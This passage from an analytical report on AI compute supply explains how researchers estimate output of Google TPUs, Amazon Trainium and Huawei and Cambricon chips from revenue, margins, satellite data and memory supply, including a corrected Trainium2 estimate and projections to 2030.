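Networking is left out because Broadcom counts it separately from custom-chip revenue. The price then follows from Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs:

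price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. The table shows Epoch AI's results for the four TPUs that Broadcom supplied in 2025. The computing power figures come from its sales data.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
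| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 |

Broadcom's margin on custom chips is much less certain than their production cost. In early 2024 Tan said it could be similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 the company repeatedly said it was lower than the overall margin, and UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45% to 50% in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed, and his answer implied roughly 60% to 65%. Epoch AI estimates around 60%, but its model lets the margin vary between 50% and 65%, so its median prices correspond to a margin of about 57%.

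Outside estimates partly support these prices. One semiconductor research firm estimated $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. But it put the v7 at only $8,000, while *The Information* reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. This disagreement matters far more now than it did in 2025, when Broadcom had shipped few v7s.

### From $12 billion to a chip count

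The last input is the mix of TPU generations. In Epoch AI's data for January to 2 November 2025, the v6e made up 87.1% of TPUs, the v5p 5.4%, the v5e 4.1% and the v7 3.4%. With that mix, the average price is about $4,400:

$12 billion ÷ $4,400 = 2.7 million TPUs

Epoch AI's own simulation gives 2.35 million for those ten months. Adding a proportionate share of the last quarter of 2024, to cover Broadcom's full fiscal year, also brings the total to about 2.7 million.

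Google doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI infers it from product announcements, press reports and conversations with experts. The experts described production as mostly "one chip at a time", with a quick switch from one generation to the next, although a cheaper chip for running models and a larger one for training may be in production together. The table shows how the estimate for the same $12 billion changes if the assumed mix is wrong.

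| Mix of TPUs | Average price | Chips | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's mix | $4,400 | 2.7 million | 2.5 million H100e |
| v7 at 10%, replacing some v6e | $4,900 | 2.4 million | 2.5 million H100e |
| v5e at 30%, replacing some v6e | $4,100 | 3.0 million | 2.2 million H100e |

Tripling the v7's share cuts the chip count by a tenth but hardly changes total computing power, because Google pays similar amounts per H100e for the v6e ($4,400) and the v7 ($5,100). The older v5e costs about $13,600 per H100e, so mistaking old chips for new ones distorts the estimate of total computing power more than the chip count.

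In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after expert feedback, modeling faster switches to new chip generations and slightly lower margins. The revision raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% but the number of chips by only about 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

The margin was a larger source of error in the 2025 chip count than the mix of chips. Epoch AI puts the average production cost for that year's mix at about $1,890 per chip. At that cost, a 50% margin gives 3.2 million chips and a 65% margin gives 2.2 million. Raising Google's assumed spending from $11 billion to $13 billion increases the count only from 2.5 million to 2.9 million.

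### TPU sales to other companies

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018. The rentals never affected the method, because Google still bought every chip from Broadcom. But in 2026, Broadcom began supplying TPUs directly to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* describes the change as part of Google's push to sell complete TPU systems to outside customers as well as rent them out.

Google's payments to Broadcom therefore no longer cover all TPUs. A researcher must add up every buyer's TPU purchases and exclude the non-TPU chips that Broadcom makes for Meta and OpenAI. Buyers are easy to misidentify. In September 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* attributed a new $10 billion order to OpenAI. The customer was Anthropic, and the order was for about 400,000 TPU v7s, according to SemiAnalysis estimates summarised in Longport's *SemiAnalysis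 in-depth interpretation of TPU*. Excluding the order as one for OpenAI's own chip would have left all of those TPUs out of the count.

The same order shows why the price must change too. Anthropic's $10 billion order works out at $25,000 per chip, about twice what Google pays for a v7, presumably because Anthropic was buying complete systems. Dividing the $10 billion by Google's price would give more than 800,000 chips. Nvidia's rack sales cause the same problem, but Epoch AI has several published prices for those racks. For its dollar totals, Epoch AI plans to replace Google's price with an average across all TPU customers.

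The legal buyer may not be an AI company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a $34.5 billion debt deal for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, in which a company called AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Such a sale still appears in Broadcom's revenue but would not appear in Anthropic's equipment purchases.

These allocations now involve large sums. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for a single quarter in late 2026, more than it earned from AI in all of fiscal 2025. If custom chips still made up 65% of that, wrongly assigning a tenth of the custom-chip revenue to TPUs would add nearly 120,000 chips to the estimate at Google's v7 price. Google's share is also getting harder to estimate. Futurum Group's *Broadcom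 Q3 FY 2026* lists Anthropic's demand at 5 gigawatts of chips in the next year and another 10 gigawatts the year after, with OpenAI's own chips to follow.

Broadcom's accounts may also become an incomplete record of Google's TPUs, because revenue from those supplied by Google's second partner, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, would not appear in them. MediaTek was reportedly reserving more wafers in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike*.

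The most recent count covers every TPU that Broadcom ships, whoever buys it. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, up about 65% from the previous quarter, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That is two and a half times the computing power in Epoch AI's January data for the same quarter of 2025, which had nearly as many chips (780,000) but 800,000 H100e.

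Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* cites a forecast of about 4.3 million TPUs for 2026 and more than 35 million by 2028. Broadcom shipped only about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, so the 2026 forecast looks far too high unless it counts something else. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports another analyst forecast of 15 million for 2028, less than half the figure Rallies cites.

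### The Trainium2 estimate that failed

Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs leads the design of Trainium. Marvell and Alchip help, but they earn much less from the work than Broadcom earns from Google's TPUs. This helps explain the low unit cost of a Trainium2, about $4,000, but it also means that researchers have no supplier whose financial reports are useful for estimating how many chips Amazon builds.

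Epoch AI therefore began with buildings. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated how many Trainium2 chips were running at two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier. For the end of 2025 it put about 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Mississippi, or 1.03 million together. It then had to allow for Trainium2 chips elsewhere:

all Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

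In January 2026, Epoch AI put the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million and noted in the dataset that it was "relatively confident" the figure exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed." Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number in March.

Much of the error came from the two shares. In a later write-up, Epoch AI put the campuses' share of Anthropic's chips at 70% to 85%, based on a SemiAnalysis estimate of what Anthropic already had before the campuses opened. It put Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60% to 90%, which it described as a rough guess. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of 1.8 million chips, and a full simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Reaching the published 2.5 million requires the lowest value of both shares. That estimate in effect placed nearly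 60% of all Trainium2 chips outside the only two sites Epoch AI had examined.

The campus counts were probably also too high. Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 chips at New Carlisle by October 2025. Replacing 714,000 with 500,000 in the formula, and leaving both shares at their midpoints, gives 1.4 million, the same number Amazon disclosed. That could be a coincidence, but Epoch AI's revised figures also suggest the counts were too high. They estimate that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2 chips in total by mid-2025, the same number that Epoch AI's data-centre model places at the two campuses by then. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon had almost no Trainium2 chips anywhere else.

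Planned capacity may have made high chip counts seem more plausible. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* projected that the largest campus would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, but a campus can take many months to fill.

### How the error could have been noticed

Evidence for a lower total was already public. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reported that when Amazon opened Project Rainier in late 2025, it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Dividing one million by Anthropic's assumed share of 60% to 90% gives a total of 1.1 to 1.7 million, without counting chips in buildings.

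In early December, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said over a million Trainium2 chips were in production, according to Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). "Over a million" is vague, but an executive promoting a chip would be unlikely to say it if the number were well above two million.

The best check came from the supply side. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times the 2024 level, which implies roughly 275,000 chips for 2024 and a two-year total of just under 1.4 million. Epoch AI's figure was 2 million for 2025 alone. Morgan Stanley's forecast was almost a year old by January 2026, so it deserved limited weight on its own, but it didn't depend on satellite images or guesses about Anthropic.

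Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and its figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of perhaps 10%. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, instead applies the figure to three generations of Trainium. This is probably a mistake, since Amazon's own wording names Trainium2.

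The error of 1.1 million chips equals about 740,000 H100e, or about 4% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the major designers had sold by the end of 2025. The correction is small for a study of the world's computing power but very large for a study of Amazon or Anthropic.

Uncertainty about Amazon's older chips is proportionally greater but less important. Estimates of the number of Trainium1 and Inferentia chips from 2024 range from 200,000, based on a SemiAnalysis chart, to about a million, based on an Omdia estimate. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million would make up less than a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon's custom chips.

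### Trainium3, MTIA and Maia

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of the chips that year, but Epoch AI considered the evidence too limited and left Trainium3 out of its original model.

Amazon's statements since then only loosely limit the number of Trainium chips. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that it was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), or about 570,000 a quarter. The figure apparently covers all its AI chips, including those it buys from Nvidia, so it is better read as a ceiling for Trainium than as an estimate. Amazon also announced in December that its custom-chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue (金融界, 2026, *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速*). But that business also includes Graviton processors and Nitro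 networking chips, and cloud customers pay for use rather than for chips, so dividing the revenue by a chip price would not yield a chip count.

Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, which may produce a proper sales record. Its next chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of that year.

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. It had only recently launched the MTIA 300, so most were probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, which each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about them. Epoch AI excludes both companies' chips from its totals. It believes the AI chip families it leaves out, including those of start-ups and Intel, together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

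That share could rise. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, and Tan told investors in March that Meta's programme was "alive and well", according to TrendForce. A researcher could start estimating OpenAI's and Meta's chips from Broadcom's revenue, but would need to know each customer's share of it and build a new bill of materials for each chip.

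## Estimating Chinese output: Huawei, Cambricon and the limits set by memory

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, but it is privately owned and does not publish how many it makes. Researchers therefore either compare analysts' counts or model the supply of the part Huawei finds hardest to get, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cambricon, a smaller rival listed in Shanghai, reports the number of units it sells, so its output is much easier to calculate. The estimates are about 800,000 Huawei chips and 110,000 Cambricon chips for 2025, and about 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is four times Huawei's in chips and about 26 times Huawei's in computing power.

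### Conflicting counts for Huawei

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Its main models in 2025 were the 910B and the 910C, which combines two 910B-type dies in one package. Epoch AI collected counts from the US Commerce Department, Bloomberg, Bernstein and SemiAnalysis before making its own. The last column of the table converts these counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) using the midpoints of Epoch AI's specifications, 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.78 for a 910C, except in Epoch AI's own row.

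| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | at most 160,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it implies over 40% more computing power because it includes far more 910Cs. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's mix of chips, mainly because SemiAnalysis explains its reasoning in much more detail. The sources disagree less about 2024. Three of the four put 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000, while the *Financial Times* reported 200,000.

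The Commerce Department's figure is the hardest to reconcile with what is known about Huawei's parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the SemiAnalysis study behind the highest count, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought these wafers for roughly $500 million through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis's counts for 2024 and 2025 together require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. The TSMC stockpile could have covered that without any dies from SMIC.

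Chinese companies had stockpiled memory too. The US announced export controls on HBM in December 2024 and began enforcing them a month later. In between, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate the whole stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

Huawei therefore had the parts for far more than 200,000 chips when Chinese buyers wanted every chip they could get. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, in which case its figure was not an estimate of total output. A total of 700,000 to 800,000 chips is much more credible.

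Huawei's statements offer a weak check. In September 2026 it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. If each one were a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 384-chip system, they would contain more than 384,000 chips, which is well below SemiAnalysis's count. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Huawei gave no breakdown of these shipments and did not say how many chips a supernode can hold.

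### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon's report for 2025 gives 117,436 units sold and 127,673 produced. Almost all of its revenue comes from one data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, but the unit counts also include small edge chips, which go into devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes them as follows:

- Production grew by 409.84% in 2025, so Cambricon made 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = 25,042 units in 2024.
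- Sales grew by 201.57%, so it sold 117,436 ÷ 3.0157, or about 38,940 units, in 2024.
- If the 25,042 units were all Siyuan 590s, the other 13,900 or so were edge chips.
- Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
- Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan, which at the same price means about 7,200 chips.
- Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

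The third step is the weakest, because it subtracts a production figure from a sales figure. Cambricon could have sold Siyuan 590s from stock that year, or made some edge chips. But outside evidence supports the split. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80% of Epoch AI's figure. That is close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

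The 2025 result hardly depends on this step. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI calculates, Cambricon sold about 14,400 of them and 103,000 Siyuan 590s. Whatever the edge chips cost, Cambricon could not have sold more than 117,436 Siyuan 590s. All estimates for Huawei are far less precise.

Converting the count to computing power brings back most of the uncertainty, because published specifications for the Siyuan 590 differ. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes each chip 0.26 H100e and the year's sales about 28,500 H100e. Using a reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations per second instead would raise the total to about 38,500 H100e. Either way, Cambricon's 2025 sales were 5% to 7% of Huawei's output in computing power.

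Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales. The company may well fall short. Its latest quarterly sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

### Why memory is scarcer than logic

Huawei had a finite stock of TSMC dies, so it increasingly depends on SMIC, which makes logic dies without the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's yields are poor, especially for large dies. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

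Huawei responded by shrinking the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, yield would rise from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would provide about 50 working dies instead of 14.

At that rate, SMIC has plenty of capacity. The model described below includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s for 2026, which need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. Making that many takes about 53,000 wafers a year, or 4,400 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need about 7% of the 2026 capacity, and about 13% even if only one die in five worked.

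Memory is much scarcer than processor dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC and TSMC dies could have supported nearly 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 if there had been enough HBM. They expected stockpiles of foreign HBM to run out and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They forecast that Huawei's output would fall, assuming no smuggling.

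### Huawei's 2026 output, source by source

Huawei got around part of the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950DT has HBM-class memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and the 950PR has cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less, while the 950DT is better suited to generating answers.

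Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The supply figures also support this view, since giving 750,000 chips 128 gigabytes of HBM each would take about three and a half times the output that Epoch AI's model implies for CXMT in 2026.

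The model assigns each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The last column is based on the chips' specifications, which put either version of the 950 at about 0.5 H100e and the 910C at about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
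| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but total computing power rises by only about two-thirds, because each 950 has less computing power, measured in H100e, than the 910C it replaces.

The 950PR accounts for half the chips. Its figure is Huawei's reported shipping plan rather than a calculation from memory supply, and Epoch AI accepts it because CXMT makes enough LPDDR to support it. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total. But the match is weaker evidence than it appears, because both numbers may rest partly on Huawei's own plans.

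The 910C figure starts from the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for a loss of 20% in packaging:

- Used: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
- Left for 2026: 166 − 122, or about 45 million gigabytes
- Chips: 45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 = about 280,000

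The result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei received 70% instead of 80%, the remainder would support only 150,000 chips.

The other 150,000 910Cs come from smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI assumes went into chips in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI bases its estimate on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which have allegedly supplied HBM to China. It divides the extra revenue by $15 per gigabyte to get the amount of memory. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and the price may be its weakest part. Memory bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to the Reuters sources that Popa cites. At $45 per gigabyte, the same money would buy memory for 50,000 chips in 2025 instead of 150,000, and for 27,000 in 2026 instead of 80,000. That would put Huawei's 2026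 total at about 1.35 million.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the earlier forecast by Patel and colleagues. They mainly missed the 950PR. They had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in this chip, which has a narrower purpose.

But recent news casts some doubt on the 240,000. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. The roadmap also scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, which leaves little time to build 320,000 of them. Without any Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

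IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year fits either total. Reaching 1.5 million would take about 930,000 more in the second half, while reaching 1.26 million would take about 690,000. Huawei has more orders than it can fill. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

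Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 total at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, which puts Huawei's computing power at 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share is only 6%. The choice of unit makes little difference. If every Nvidia chip counted as only 2.3 H100e, the 8-bit rating of a B300, Nvidia's total would fall to about 13.6 million H100e and Huawei's share would be 6.5%.

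### Alibaba, Baidu and the other Chinese designers

Huawei and Cambricon account for only part of Chinese output. Epoch AI does not track Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, or Baidu's, Kunlunxin. Both supply their parent companies' data centres, so some of their chips never appear as sales to an outside customer. The same is true of Google's TPUs, but researchers can use Broadcom's accounts to estimate TPU output and have no equivalent for T-Head or Kunlunxin.

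Chinese vendors other than Huawei and Cambricon could matter a good deal. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that vendors other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 740,000 chips, more than Huawei did. If Cambricon sold 250,000 of them, half its target for the year, then T-Head, Kunlunxin and the rest, possibly including foreign vendors, sold about 490,000. Many of these chips may be much less powerful than an Ascend, so the count is a poor measure of computing power.

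It is unclear where the other designers get all their memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. If Huawei's share is enough for 240,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, the rest of CXMT's output would be enough for only about 85,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of a Siyuan 590. Cambricon's target alone is six times that. The other designers must therefore use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, use other kinds of memory, or miss their targets. If they hold more of the stockpile than Epoch AI assumes, there is less of it for Huawei's chips.

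Alibaba may have an advantage because its cloud division owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is a major customer (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). But Wang, Xie and Patel expect only Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to adopt CXMT's HBM.

### CXMT's expansion

At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that number to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

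Those wafers would still produce relatively little memory. For HBM3 with eight stacked dies, Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's memory dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 = about 25%

They expected worse yields for stacks of twelve dies. In October, Reuters reported yields of 20% to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E, the next generation, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT may therefore be slightly ahead of their forecast. Popa writes that CXMT planned to start limited production within two months, although one of Reuters' sources said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

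CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly, because ordinary memory earns it higher margins and provides over three times as many bits per wafer. Its stock-market prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers a month assumes that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would, so the projections for Huawei depend partly on a guess about policy.

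The estimate also depends on timing. Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as rates reached at the end of each year and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so wafers that CXMT starts after July 2026 add nothing to Huawei's output that year. Under these two assumptions, the estimate for 2026 is 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Multiplying December's 30,000 wafers by twelve would give nearly a million, about four times as many.

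### Projections to 2028 and 2030

For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT meets the wafer forecast and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% in 2026 to 44% in the next two years.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, while Nvidia's total grows to nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia's would be more than 20 times Huawei's. Measured in memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

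A million H100e is only slightly more than Huawei's estimated output from all sources in 2026. Once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, two years of rapid growth in Chinese HBM would do little more than replace that stockpile and the 950PR's cheaper memory. Huawei's output could therefore stagnate or even fall in 2027 unless the company keeps smuggling HBM or selling chips that don't need it.

Memory supply accounts for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei by 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it has access to only 11 times as much memory but gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's designs improve faster partly because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

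Huawei's latest roadmap may add to this problem. In September 2025 the company scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it moved the first version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, with a 960PR to follow in the third. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's memory as 288 gigabytes. That is three times the figure for the 950DT in Epoch AI's model for 2026, while computing power only about doubles. If memory remains the limit, switching to the 960DT early would let Huawei make only a third as many chips, with about a third less computing power in total, although each chip would be more useful.

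In a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

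More wafers account for only part of that increase. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will sell only the Ascend 980, and that this chip will have four times the computing power of a 960 but only a third more memory, which triples the computing power per gigabyte. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications, and SMIC will probably still be unable to make transistors denser than those of a 5-nanometre process. Huawei plans to address this by stacking logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. With the lower estimate of 1.4 million wafers, and everything else unchanged, the total would be 8 to 13 million H100e.

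### How Huawei could do better than these estimates

Huawei's most impressive products are its large linked systems. A CloudMatrix 384 provides about 300 H100e of computing power, compared with 165 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips to provide about 4,100 H100e. Huawei has also announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips with about the same computing power.

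These systems help customers use weak chips together, but they don't increase the number of chips. All the Ascend 950s in the 2026 estimate would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. Performance also depends on which chips are exchanging data. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, even when all the others are busy. The SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system, so messages between distant chips share links that may be congested.

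This arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models well. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds fewer of them and the messages between chips are small. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between distant parts of the SuperPoD, so its performance on other work is unknown.

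Software could make a larger difference. SemiAnalysis found that switching from one program for running language models to another raised the output of the same Nvidia chips from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (words or parts of words) per second per chip. Huawei's software has more room to improve than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Since then, Huawei has released much of its software as open source and given the 950 hardware support for the programming style that Nvidia's CUDA uses.

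Chinese developers also have a strong reason to make Ascend chips work, since they can't buy enough Nvidia chips. But Huawei reported only 5,270 monthly active developers in September. If better software doubled the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, the gap in 2026 would narrow from 26 times to 13 times.

The Ascend 950PR is a stronger reason to doubt the projections for 2027 and 2028, which leave out chips without HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep using slower memory, but the 960PR now suggests that it might, if that chip follows the 950PR's design. If Huawei made 1.5 million 960PRs in 2028, twice its planned number of 950PRs, at about one H100e each, its output would rise from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. That would be a large improvement for Chinese buyers but still only about 2.5% of Nvidia's projected output. In an extreme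 case, smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei's Chinese supply in 2028 would raise output to about 11 million H100e, but that HBM would cost over $40 billion even at normal prices.

Huawei has already begun to rent out its newest chips abroad. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened to foreign customers on 30 November. This could mean that supply has improved, but Huawei may instead be reserving some scarce chips to win those customers.

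Huawei reportedly expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which gives no reason to think that it makes far more chips than the model estimates. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that revenue is $8,000 each, close to the roughly $8,500 that Cambricon earned per Siyuan 590 in 2025. It is also 3.6% of the $334 billion that Nvidia's Data Center division earned in the four quarters to October 2026, nearly the same as Huawei's estimated share of computing power.

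Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for around $20,000. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $4,800 in revenue for each of the other 1.18 million chips. Either the 950DT sells for much less, or Huawei expects to deliver fewer of them in 2026 than the 320,000 in the model.

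## Working out who owns and who uses the chips

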